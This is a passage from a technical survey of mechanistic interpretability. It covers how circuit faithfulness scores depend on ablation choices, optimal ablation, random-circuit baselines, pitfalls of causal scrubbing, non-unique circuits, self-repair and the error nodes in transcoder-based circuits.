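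He proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging each explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing between two mechanisms the model might be using. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they understand language and write plausible continuations.

### One circuit, many scores

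Even with a fixed zero point, the score depends on how researchers run the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that they have to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to replace them with
- which positions in the text to treat separately
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
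- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices. The researchers then varied the test of Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, which had originally scored 87%:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower |
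| Ignore the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for the other order |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

The drop from resampling was statistically significant when they ablated nodes but not when they ablated edges.

The last row of the table concerns only the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A sentence on which the model barely prefers either name can have an enormous effect on this second average. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence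 scores 20,000%. The researchers found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably for this reason.

They point out that a score above 100% or below 0% would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to do. The researchers illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose parameters come from a known program instead of from training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads the current position directly from the input. Under zero ablation, we set that connection to zero and the head loses its position information, so the connection seems essential and belongs to the circuit. Under resampling, we take the connection's value from another input. This changes nothing because the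 position information is the same in every input, so the connection is not part of the circuit.

An earlier comparison had tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods rely on resampling or approximate it. All three seemed to make mistakes. When the researchers tested them against the resampling circuit instead and had all three ablate edges, each method found that circuit perfectly.

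In the indirect-object task, mean ablation preserves the signal that the next word should be a name. A researcher who wanted the circuit to include the source of that signal could use zero ablation instead. The paper recommends testing a circuit at the level at which it was specified, so a circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges. For most of the other choices, the paper finds no single correct option.

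### The least harmful replacement

Li and Janson argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information that the component normally provides, and only this damage shows what the component contributed. It may also insert misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. If a head's output on a sentence about Mary is replaced with its output on a sentence about Alice, the model may behave as if it were reading about Alice, or it may receive conflicting information because other heads still indicate Mary.

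Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average damage from setting the output to a. The best constant is the value of a that makes g(a) lowest, so zero ablation, which does damage g(0), and mean ablation, which does g(mean), can't do less. Resampling draws a at random, so its damage is an average of values of g(a), which can't be lower than the lowest value. If three equally likely outputs do damage of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, resampling does 0.5 on average, while the best constant does 0.2 or less. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing, since the constant contains no more information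 about the input than a resampled output does.

Optimal ablation did much less damage than the other methods when applied to single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, it did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation.

They then used software to search for good circuits under each method. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the full model 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, 88% lower than the best under resampling, and 32% lower than the best when the names in the same sentence were replaced with random ones.

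Circuits that people found by hand also looked better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, software could find smaller circuits with 84–85% less divergence than the published indirect object circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. For the greater-year task, the corresponding figures were 70–84% and 42%. Li and Janson conclude that the replacements may have caused some of the divergence that earlier tests attributed to flaws in these circuits.

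That is plausible, but optimal ablation could mislead in Redwood's dropout example just as mean ablation does. The best constant for module M2 might make the model switch to its backup, M3, so M2 would appear to do nothing. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without M2. Redwood Research asked instead whether the current model uses the information in M2, and objected to methods that in effect test a slightly different model.

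### Comparing circuits with random ones

Another way to interpret a score is to check how often a random circuit would match it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models, which handle induction, indirect objects, predicting a later year, and Python documentation.

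They began with three strict tests, which don't need a score to interpret:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input has no statistical relationship with how well the full model does.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the researchers had added at random.

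The hand-built circuits behaved as expected, but none of the other four passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, and the Python circuit passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect objects and greater years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the greater-year circuit with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model.

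An easier test compared each circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had enough edges. The indirect object and greater-year circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Python circuits did better than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Beating a random circuit rules out luck, but it is easier than it sounds. Suppose a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability. The chance that it includes all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A random circuit can therefore contain most of the model and still break the mechanism. A circuit that beats it must contain some important edges, but may leave out other important ones.

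Shi and colleagues also found that removing each circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the replacement activations came from a similar input with the key words changed, removing the circuits for indirect objects and greater years did even more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

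### Scores over many sizes

A larger circuit can usually reproduce more of the model's behaviour, so a score also needs a size to go with it. The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues therefore tests each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. At each size, it calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. The replacement values come from a specified alternative input, such as the same question with the answers in another order.

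MIB then combines the ten results in two ways, because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It rewards methods for finding parts that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards them for matching the model, including parts that make it worse, and a perfect score is 0. These are some of the results on the second score for Llama 3.1 8B:

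| How the method ranks parts | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Estimated effect of each node | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Estimated effect of each edge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| More careful estimate for each edge | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

If a circuit reproduces nothing until it contains half the edges, and faithfulness then rises in a straight line to 1, the area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The random circuits did about this badly, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a random circuit can be very large and still not work.

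The scores near zero are harder to interpret, because circuits with less than 1% of the edges, such as Conmy and colleagues' greater-year circuit with 0.2%, have almost no effect on them. If such circuits have a faithfulness between 0 and 1, they add at most 0.01 to the total, so a method could score 0.01 or 0.02 even if all its circuits of that size failed completely. Mueller and colleagues designed these scores to compare search methods, not to judge individual circuits, and the scores don't show how much of a behaviour a circuit small enough for a person to describe can explain.

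MIB also includes a model trained to use a known circuit for indirect objects. For this model, the benchmark measures how often a method ranks an edge from the true circuit above one from outside it, so random ranking would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. The method that measures each edge's effect exactly instead of estimating it had the best result on GPT-2 small, with an area of 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

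The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models for testing explanations, uses a different standard. Researchers use what they understand of a model's mechanism to estimate its accuracy, then compare the estimate with the true accuracy. For a model that chooses among ten numbers, someone who knew nothing else might estimate 10%. Better explanations should give closer estimates, which are judged against those obtained by using the same amount of compute to run the model on random inputs. With 10,000 random inputs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. The organisation conjectures that some method of estimating from the mechanism can always do at least as well as sampling, provided it is given suitable advice about the model.

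## Can a wrong explanation pass, or a right one fail?

A false hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss, and a roughly correct one can score badly. Researchers have studied when this happens by running the tests on programs and networks whose algorithms they already know.

### Adding four digits in 24 orders

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replaces the neural network with a small program that adds four digits from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. It tests a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders, resampling 10,000 times under each.

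The true order gave a squared error of 0, and shuffling the labels gave 68.2. Starting with b + a instead of a + b made no difference, as expected. Otherwise, the error rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

On the input [4, 9, 6, 1], for example, the program's first step gives 4 + 9 = 13. Under the hypothesis that the program adds the last two digits first, causal scrubbing may replace the 13 with the first step's output on any input whose last two digits sum to 7. One such input is [2, 3, 5, 2], where the first step gives 5, so the total comes out wrong.

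In this case, the score was therefore a good guide to whether a hypothesis was true. But the program always adds correctly, and each step has an effect that nothing else duplicates or hides. Several kinds of false hypothesis score much higher when those conditions don't hold.

### Features that usually agree, and algorithms that always do

Suppose a component checks whether a number from 1 to 100 is above 50, but the hypothesis is that it checks whether the number is above 51. The two checks disagree only on 51. Scrubbing produces a wrong answer about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis scores 96%. The two count tests for parentheses were a real example of this. Redwood Research considers such near misses a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct, and thinks how much they matter depends on how reliable the explanation needs to be.

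If two algorithms always give the same output on the test data, the score can't distinguish them. *Practical Pitfalls* includes a program that takes two digits x and y from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y had a scrubbed loss of 0, because the two checks are equivalent for positive numbers. But if x is 2 and y is −1, the hypothesis predicts the wrong output, because 2 is greater than −1 but 1/2 is not less than −1.

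Adding detail to a hypothesis can help expose a wrong explanation. A hypothesis with a single node that sorts a list will pass whether the model uses the quicksort or the mergesort algorithm. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls*, Buck Shlegeris pointed out that a hypothesis with a separate node for each stage of quicksort would fail if the model used mergesort.

### Gains that cancel losses

A false hypothesis can also pass if the swaps lower the loss on some inputs as much as they raise it on others, because the score depends on average loss. *Practical Pitfalls* gives two examples.

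In the first, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The program returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. The researchers count this as 100% of the loss recovered, though strictly the percentage is undefined, because the program does no better than shuffled labels even before scrubbing.

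The second example doesn't have this problem. The program adds three digits and a fourth number that is either 1 or −1, but it always adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that the fourth number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Fourth number | After the swap | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

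The four cases are equally common, so the average error stays at 2. Shuffled labels give an average error of 6, so the hypothesis scores 100%. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6, but shuffled labels would give about 55, so the score would still be 96%.

Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, because swaps can't improve a perfect answer. There is almost no room for it in the parenthesis classifier, which has a loss of 0.0003, but plenty in a language model predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore advise caution with models that do badly on the task, and recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, which would have revealed the cancellation in both examples.

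### Missing suppressors and diluted noise

Looking at individual inputs doesn't reveal every omission. A model may use a rule of thumb that works on only some inputs and have a component that suppresses the rule on the others. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressor only does harm, as the negative name movers mostly do in indirect object identification. An explanation that leaves out the suppressor will overestimate how much the rule contributes, and that overestimate can offset the effect of a second omission.

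A reply in the discussion of Redwood Research's appendix illustrates this with a model whose three components add up to

sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

Suppose a model has three components. The second does the same thing as the first, and the third cancels the second. An explanation that names only the first component reproduces the model's output exactly on every input, but it misses the other two.

Scrubbing can also improve a model's performance by making noise from different components sometimes cancel. Suppose two components always add the same interference to the output, either 1 or −1. Together they add 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis ignores this real relationship and allows each component to run on a different input, their errors cancel half the time. The average squared error then falls to 2, and the score goes up.

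This happened in Redwood's parenthesis experiments. In experiment 3a, which took head 2.1's input at each position from a different string, stray signs of failure had made the model reject balanced strings. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could make the hypothesis more specific by splitting the input at each position into terms and taking the terms from separate strings:

| Experiment | Strings used at each position | Loss | Loss recovered |
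|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | One for the whole sum | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3d | One for the first layer's attention and the first two MLPs, and a random one for the rest | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3c | One for the first layer's attention, one for each of the first two MLPs, and a random one for the rest | 0.69 | 84% |

The more specific hypothesis raised the score, although it permits more swaps and so would be expected to lower it. The score rose because the stray signs were spread over several terms, and mixing terms from different strings removed some of them. The researchers concluded that the improvements weren't legitimate.

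Experiment 3b, which corrected the horizon test to match what head 0.0 actually attends to, also scored 84%. A real improvement and a spurious one therefore changed the loss by almost the same amount, and Redwood could tell them apart only by working out why the loss had changed.

### An adversary who may add claims

Redwood Research proposed a fix in which an adversary tries to change the score by adding claims to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the added claims permit it. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

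For experiments 3c and 3d, the adversary could require all the terms at a position to come from the same string. That would turn both experiments back into 3a, and the score would drop to 77%.

Redwood Research gives another example, a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

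One false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds but knows the right answer in hard ones. To test it, causal scrubbing replaces half of the hard inputs with easy inputs on which the model happens to give the correct answer for the hard one. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the hypothesis allows replacements that supply correct answers. An adversary can prevent this by adding the claim that the type of round matters. Hard inputs then replace only hard inputs, and the average returns to 0.25.

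The adversary can also show that the explanation in the XOR example is wrong, by adding the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. The program is always wrong on those inputs, so keeping the first bit there preserves its mistakes, while scrambling it elsewhere still makes some of its correct answers wrong. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

But no added claim can expose the hypothesis in the example with the fourth number. The algorithm draws the original and the replacement from the same group, however the adversary divides up the inputs, so swaps from 1 to −1 are as common as swaps from −1 to 1, and the average error stays at 2. A harsher adversary could choose the worst permitted swap instead of a random one. Always setting the fourth number to 1 would raise the average error to 3. Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls* discussed tests of this kind, and one of the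 post's researchers noted that the worst case probably reveals less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Redwood Research left other problems open. The adversary might rewrite the model's graph in a form that can't be combined with the original hypothesis, a problem the Alignment Research Center had worked on but not solved. Researchers would also need a way to reward specific explanations, and the final explanation might be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. It compares explanations to arguments that are reasonable given the evidence so far but may be overturned by a further argument.

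Shlegeris later regretted that Redwood had described causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now thinks of it as a way to compute one especially aggressive prediction of a hypothesis, which is that making all the permitted swaps won't change the average result. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the hypothesis has a problem, but a false hypothesis can also make a true prediction.

### When a correct account scores badly

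A hypothesis that is exactly true can't fail causal scrubbing, because every swap it permits is harmless, so making all of them is harmless too. Shlegeris was therefore unsympathetic to the complaint that the test is too strict, although he was unsure how bad a middling score is.

In practice, though, researchers write hypotheses that are roughly true, or true only in normal use. Suppose two components each encode a sum and the language of the question, English or French. Researchers leave the language out of the hypothesis because it doesn't affect the model's answer. But in normal use, the two components always encode the same language. Causal scrubbing may take one component's activation from an English question and the other's from a French one. The model has never processed that combination, so it may answer badly.

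The hypothesis was strictly false, because it implied that the two components needn't agree, but the explanation was correct for any question the model would receive. Redwood Research recognised this difficulty when deciding how to sample unimportant inputs. Its researchers thought these inputs should keep some of the relationships they have in ordinary data, but weren't sure which ones.

A low score may also come from a minor inaccuracy, because small errors can add up, as they did across the 40 positions that head 2.1 reads.

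Random interference counts against a good explanation if researchers compare individual outputs instead of average loss. Suppose a model's answers are 0.1 too high on half the inputs and 0.1 too low on the rest. Shuffling these errors among the inputs leaves the average squared error at 0.01, but the scrubbed answer differs from the model's by 0.2 on half the inputs.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, Shlegeris defended the use of average loss and thought an explanation could leave out rules of thumb that sometimes affect the model's output but not its average performance. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a circuit left over from memorising training examples might look like harmless noise on one dataset but ruin the model's performance on another. If the explanation ignores that circuit, researchers may predict the wrong result on the new data.

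### Networks with a known circuit

The programs in these examples are much simpler than a trained network. A tool called Tracr produces something a little closer to one by converting a program into the parameters of a transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. But most of the parameters and activations in such a transformer are zero, and no features share neurons. A method that works on this kind of transformer may not work on a network that learned its task from data.

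Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking networks to follow known circuits. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. They built on an existing training method that makes matching swaps in the program and the network, and rewards the network for giving the same output as the program.

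Networks trained this way reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy but didn't follow the intended circuits. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of components outside the circuit, which the interchange test had not swapped, and the output often changed.

Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and the hypothesised circuit is a single node p, which holds x. Two other nodes, q and r, also hold x, and the output is 3p + 2 + q − r. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping p gives 3 × 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the hypothesis predicts. But swapping q alone gives 3 + 2 + 4 − 1 = 8, where the hypothesis predicts 5. Causal scrubbing would also miss this if it ran q and r on the same random input, as it does by default, because they would still cancel.

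Gupta and colleagues therefore penalized any change in the output when they swapped a component outside the circuit. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no swap outside it changed the answer. They also examined one network's parameters and found them distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's are.

These networks also show how a correct circuit can fail. With resampling or mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the answers, but with zero ablation, some components outside it did too. One explanation is that training lets components outside the circuit add a constant, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

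Knowing the correct circuit makes it easier to compare search methods. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm was clearly better at finding the known circuits than an older method called subnetwork probing, a difference that hadn't appeared when researchers tested both against circuits found by hand. However, each network in the benchmark is tiny and does only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks is unlikely to find it in a large language model.

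### Several circuits that all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria always single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. In a network that computes XOR, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations (accounts of what its parts do), which makes roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

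Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, and found 159 minimal mappings that passed perfectly. Larger networks had many more explanations, and part of a network that recognises handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits. Sutter and colleagues showed how easily an algorithm can fit when alignments are flexible, but Méloux and colleagues found this many explanations under ordinary criteria.

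*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, and gives a reason to expect such circuits in large models. The number of possible sets of edges grows so fast with model size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same output. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small differences in output don't change the answer.

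Tests on trained language models give similar but less dramatic results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

*ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) proposes measuring the problem by comparing circuits that are equally small and all pass. Its redundancy score takes the two most different circuits and gives the share of their combined components that appear in only one of them. The score was 0 in artificial networks with a single mechanism. It was 0.67 when two interchangeable parts fed one final node, because each circuit contained the final node and one of the parts, so two of the three components appeared in only one circuit.

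Uyar then applied the method to GPT-2 small, dividing it into 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A circuit passed if replacing all the other components changed the logit difference by no more than 10%, measured on each prompt and then averaged.

| Task | Average size of the smallest passing circuit | Redundancy score | Overlap between repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 124 of 156 | 0.36 | 68% |
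| Induction | 93 of 156 | 0.59 | 41% |

In one run on a different kind of induction prompt, the redundancy score reached 0.93, so the two circuits shared only about a fifteenth of their combined components. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 has two separate induction mechanisms, because many of the components that differ between passing circuits may contribute little. In an earlier run, which Uyar includes only to illustrate the output format, two passing circuits had 24 components each and shared four. Only the first MLP was necessary on its own, and both circuits contained it. Despite the method's name, these results also use simple activation swaps instead of causal scrubbing, which might reject some of the alternative circuits.

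Alternative circuits matter if they describe different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and treats them largely as different structures that do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how to find and evaluate a circuit, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. It also traces how the choice of analysis could affect what a company might report to a regulator about its model.

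## What is in the part the explanations leave out?

Circuit explanations leave out some steps that a slightly longer account would include. They also leave out noise, and some of what they omit may have no short description. How much each omission counts against an explanation depends on its kind and on what the explanation is for.

| What the explanation misses | Example |
|---|---|
| Extra paths through the same heads | In GPT-2 small, name movers can read the induction heads' output directly |
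| Features with slightly different boundaries | Head 0.0 in the parenthesis classifier gives some weight to earlier parentheses |
| Exceptions in certain contexts | The previous-token head skips apostrophes and articles |
| Backup components | Other heads output "Mary" after researchers remove the name movers |
| Many small contributions | Millions of weak connections each lower the loss slightly |
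| Interference | A neuron shared by two features adds an error whenever both are present |

### Paths, boundaries and exceptions

Variengien's tests of the indirect object circuit suggest that its list of heads was largely right but its list of connections was too short.

A feature with the wrong boundaries is harder to notice, because the description agrees with the model on most inputs. Redwood's first description of head 0.0 made this mistake by ignoring earlier parentheses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with features found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. People's descriptions of these features are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when each one activates and how strongly, and the researchers consider this a major source of error.

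Exceptions make an explanation longer without raising its score much. Redwood's list of exceptions for the previous-token head raised the score for the keys by only three points, and the researchers knew of other exceptions they hadn't listed.

### Telling structure from noise

Refining the hypothesis can show whether part of the remainder is structured. If a more accurate version raises the score, the earlier one missed something real. Refinement showed, for example, that the last three tokens matter for induction.

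But a refinement can raise the score without explaining more of the model's behaviour. In the parenthesis experiments, the score sometimes rose only because mixing inputs removed noise. A control can help detect this, as when Zhang and colleagues checked that their enlarged indirect object circuit reproduced far more of the model's errors than circuits with random additions did. If no refinement raises the score, the unexplained remainder may be noise, or nobody may have thought of the right claim yet.

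Scrambling a separate error term, as Redwood Research does, tests the claim that something is noise. In the example of two variables that share a neuron, x₁ and x₂ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the neuron squares a weighted sum of them:

(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² = c²·x₁² + d²·x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

If the task requires only x₁² and x₂², the last term is interference. Causal scrubbing replaces this term with its value on another random input. If cd is 1, the term's average square is 4 before and after the swap. The term is uncorrelated with the rest of the error in both cases, so the average loss doesn't change.

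Now suppose a later component subtracts x₁x₂, which cancels half of the interference and leaves x₁x₂, whose average square is 1. If scrubbing swaps the neuron's interference but not the later correction, the correction no longer matches the interference, and the average square rises to 4 + 1 = 5. The higher loss shows that the model was compensating for the interference.

Treating interference as noise is legitimate only if the rest of the model doesn't respond to it in a way that affects the loss. Redwood's researchers argue that adding an error term is the right explanation if the model really does represent more features in exchange for random errors, though they acknowledge that it might seem vacuous. But the explanation becomes about as large as the model would be if its features didn't share neurons. Researchers also need a hypothesis about the features first, because the method doesn't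 find them.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a related kind of interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream is only 256 numbers wide, so the tokens have to share directions. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices to get the direct effect of each token or feature on every other. They call each of these effects a *virtual weight*.

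The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Yet the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, the prediction gets worse. Training could presumably remove the weight only by changing vectors that useful connections also rely on.

### Components that compensate

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation like that of the backup name movers also occurs on ordinary text, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They call it *self-repair*.

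A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Self-repair is the difference between two changes that follow an ablation:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

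Some of this happens without any backup component. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

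Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for a head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of them with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

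In another mechanism, neurons normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

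But the neurons that compensate for an ablated head vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, in ways that mostly cancel out. An explanation could describe the few large responses, but probably not all the small ones.

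Self-repair can bias ablation scores in both directions. A circuit that omits a head but includes the components that compensate for it will seem more complete than it is. If researchers instead ablate the circuit to test whether it is necessary, components elsewhere may compensate, making the circuit seem less important than it is. On some tokens, later components add back more than the ablation removed, so a useful head can look harmful.

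Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about this when the aim is only to find the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones stand out, though it may change whether borderline components count as important. To reduce the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, keeping the normalisation fixed, or ablating single paths instead of whole components.

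They also offer a speculative explanation for self-repair, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the error that remains. If an early head doesn't supply the missing name, a later head that is able to will supply it. A "backup" head would then be an ordinary head operating as usual, and an explanation could describe the rule it follows instead of listing it as a spare.

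Researchers can look for backups by combining two kinds of test, as in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). One test damages a component in a normal run, and the other restores it in a damaged run. With two components, the results should look like this:

| How the components combine | Damage one in a normal run | Restore one in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | No change | Behaviour returns |
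| AND: both are needed | Behaviour is lost | No change |
| ADDER: each contributes a share | Part is lost | Part returns |

A search that only damages normal runs will therefore miss both components of an OR pair.

### Many small contributions

Turner and colleagues also tested how many connections their one-layer model needs. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. The researchers estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

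Most of the connections are therefore dispensable, but the remaining 15% are still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers used a random sample to estimate how the benefit is spread over the weights that lower the loss. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require 2.4% of all the virtual weights, or about 8 million. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates don't include the effects of removing many weights together.

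This computation may have a short description in other units, although it looks as if it has none. For example, the model might group tokens by language or part of speech, so that one rule about groups could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues think their result is more informative about the units they used than about whether a short description exists.

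### Do finer units shrink the remainder?

An attention head or an MLP block can do many unrelated jobs, so explanations may leave out some of the model's behaviour because they use units that are too large. Sparse autoencoder features are smaller, but they reproduce each activation only approximately. A *transcoder* uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

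Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used autoencoder features to study how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". They measured faithfulness on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. When they used neurons as nodes instead, accounting for half of the performance took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

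But the researchers let the circuits include the autoencoders' errors as nodes, and a single error node can contain any amount of uninterpreted information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted both models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because the early layers mostly respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

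Marks and colleagues interpreted even smaller circuits by hand. To keep the labelling manageable, they chose circuits with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the relative clause to the verb.

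Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the cases tested, all of which were tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

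When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an *error node*. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly only because this part was added back. On one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

These are some published figures for how much of the activations such features fail to reproduce:

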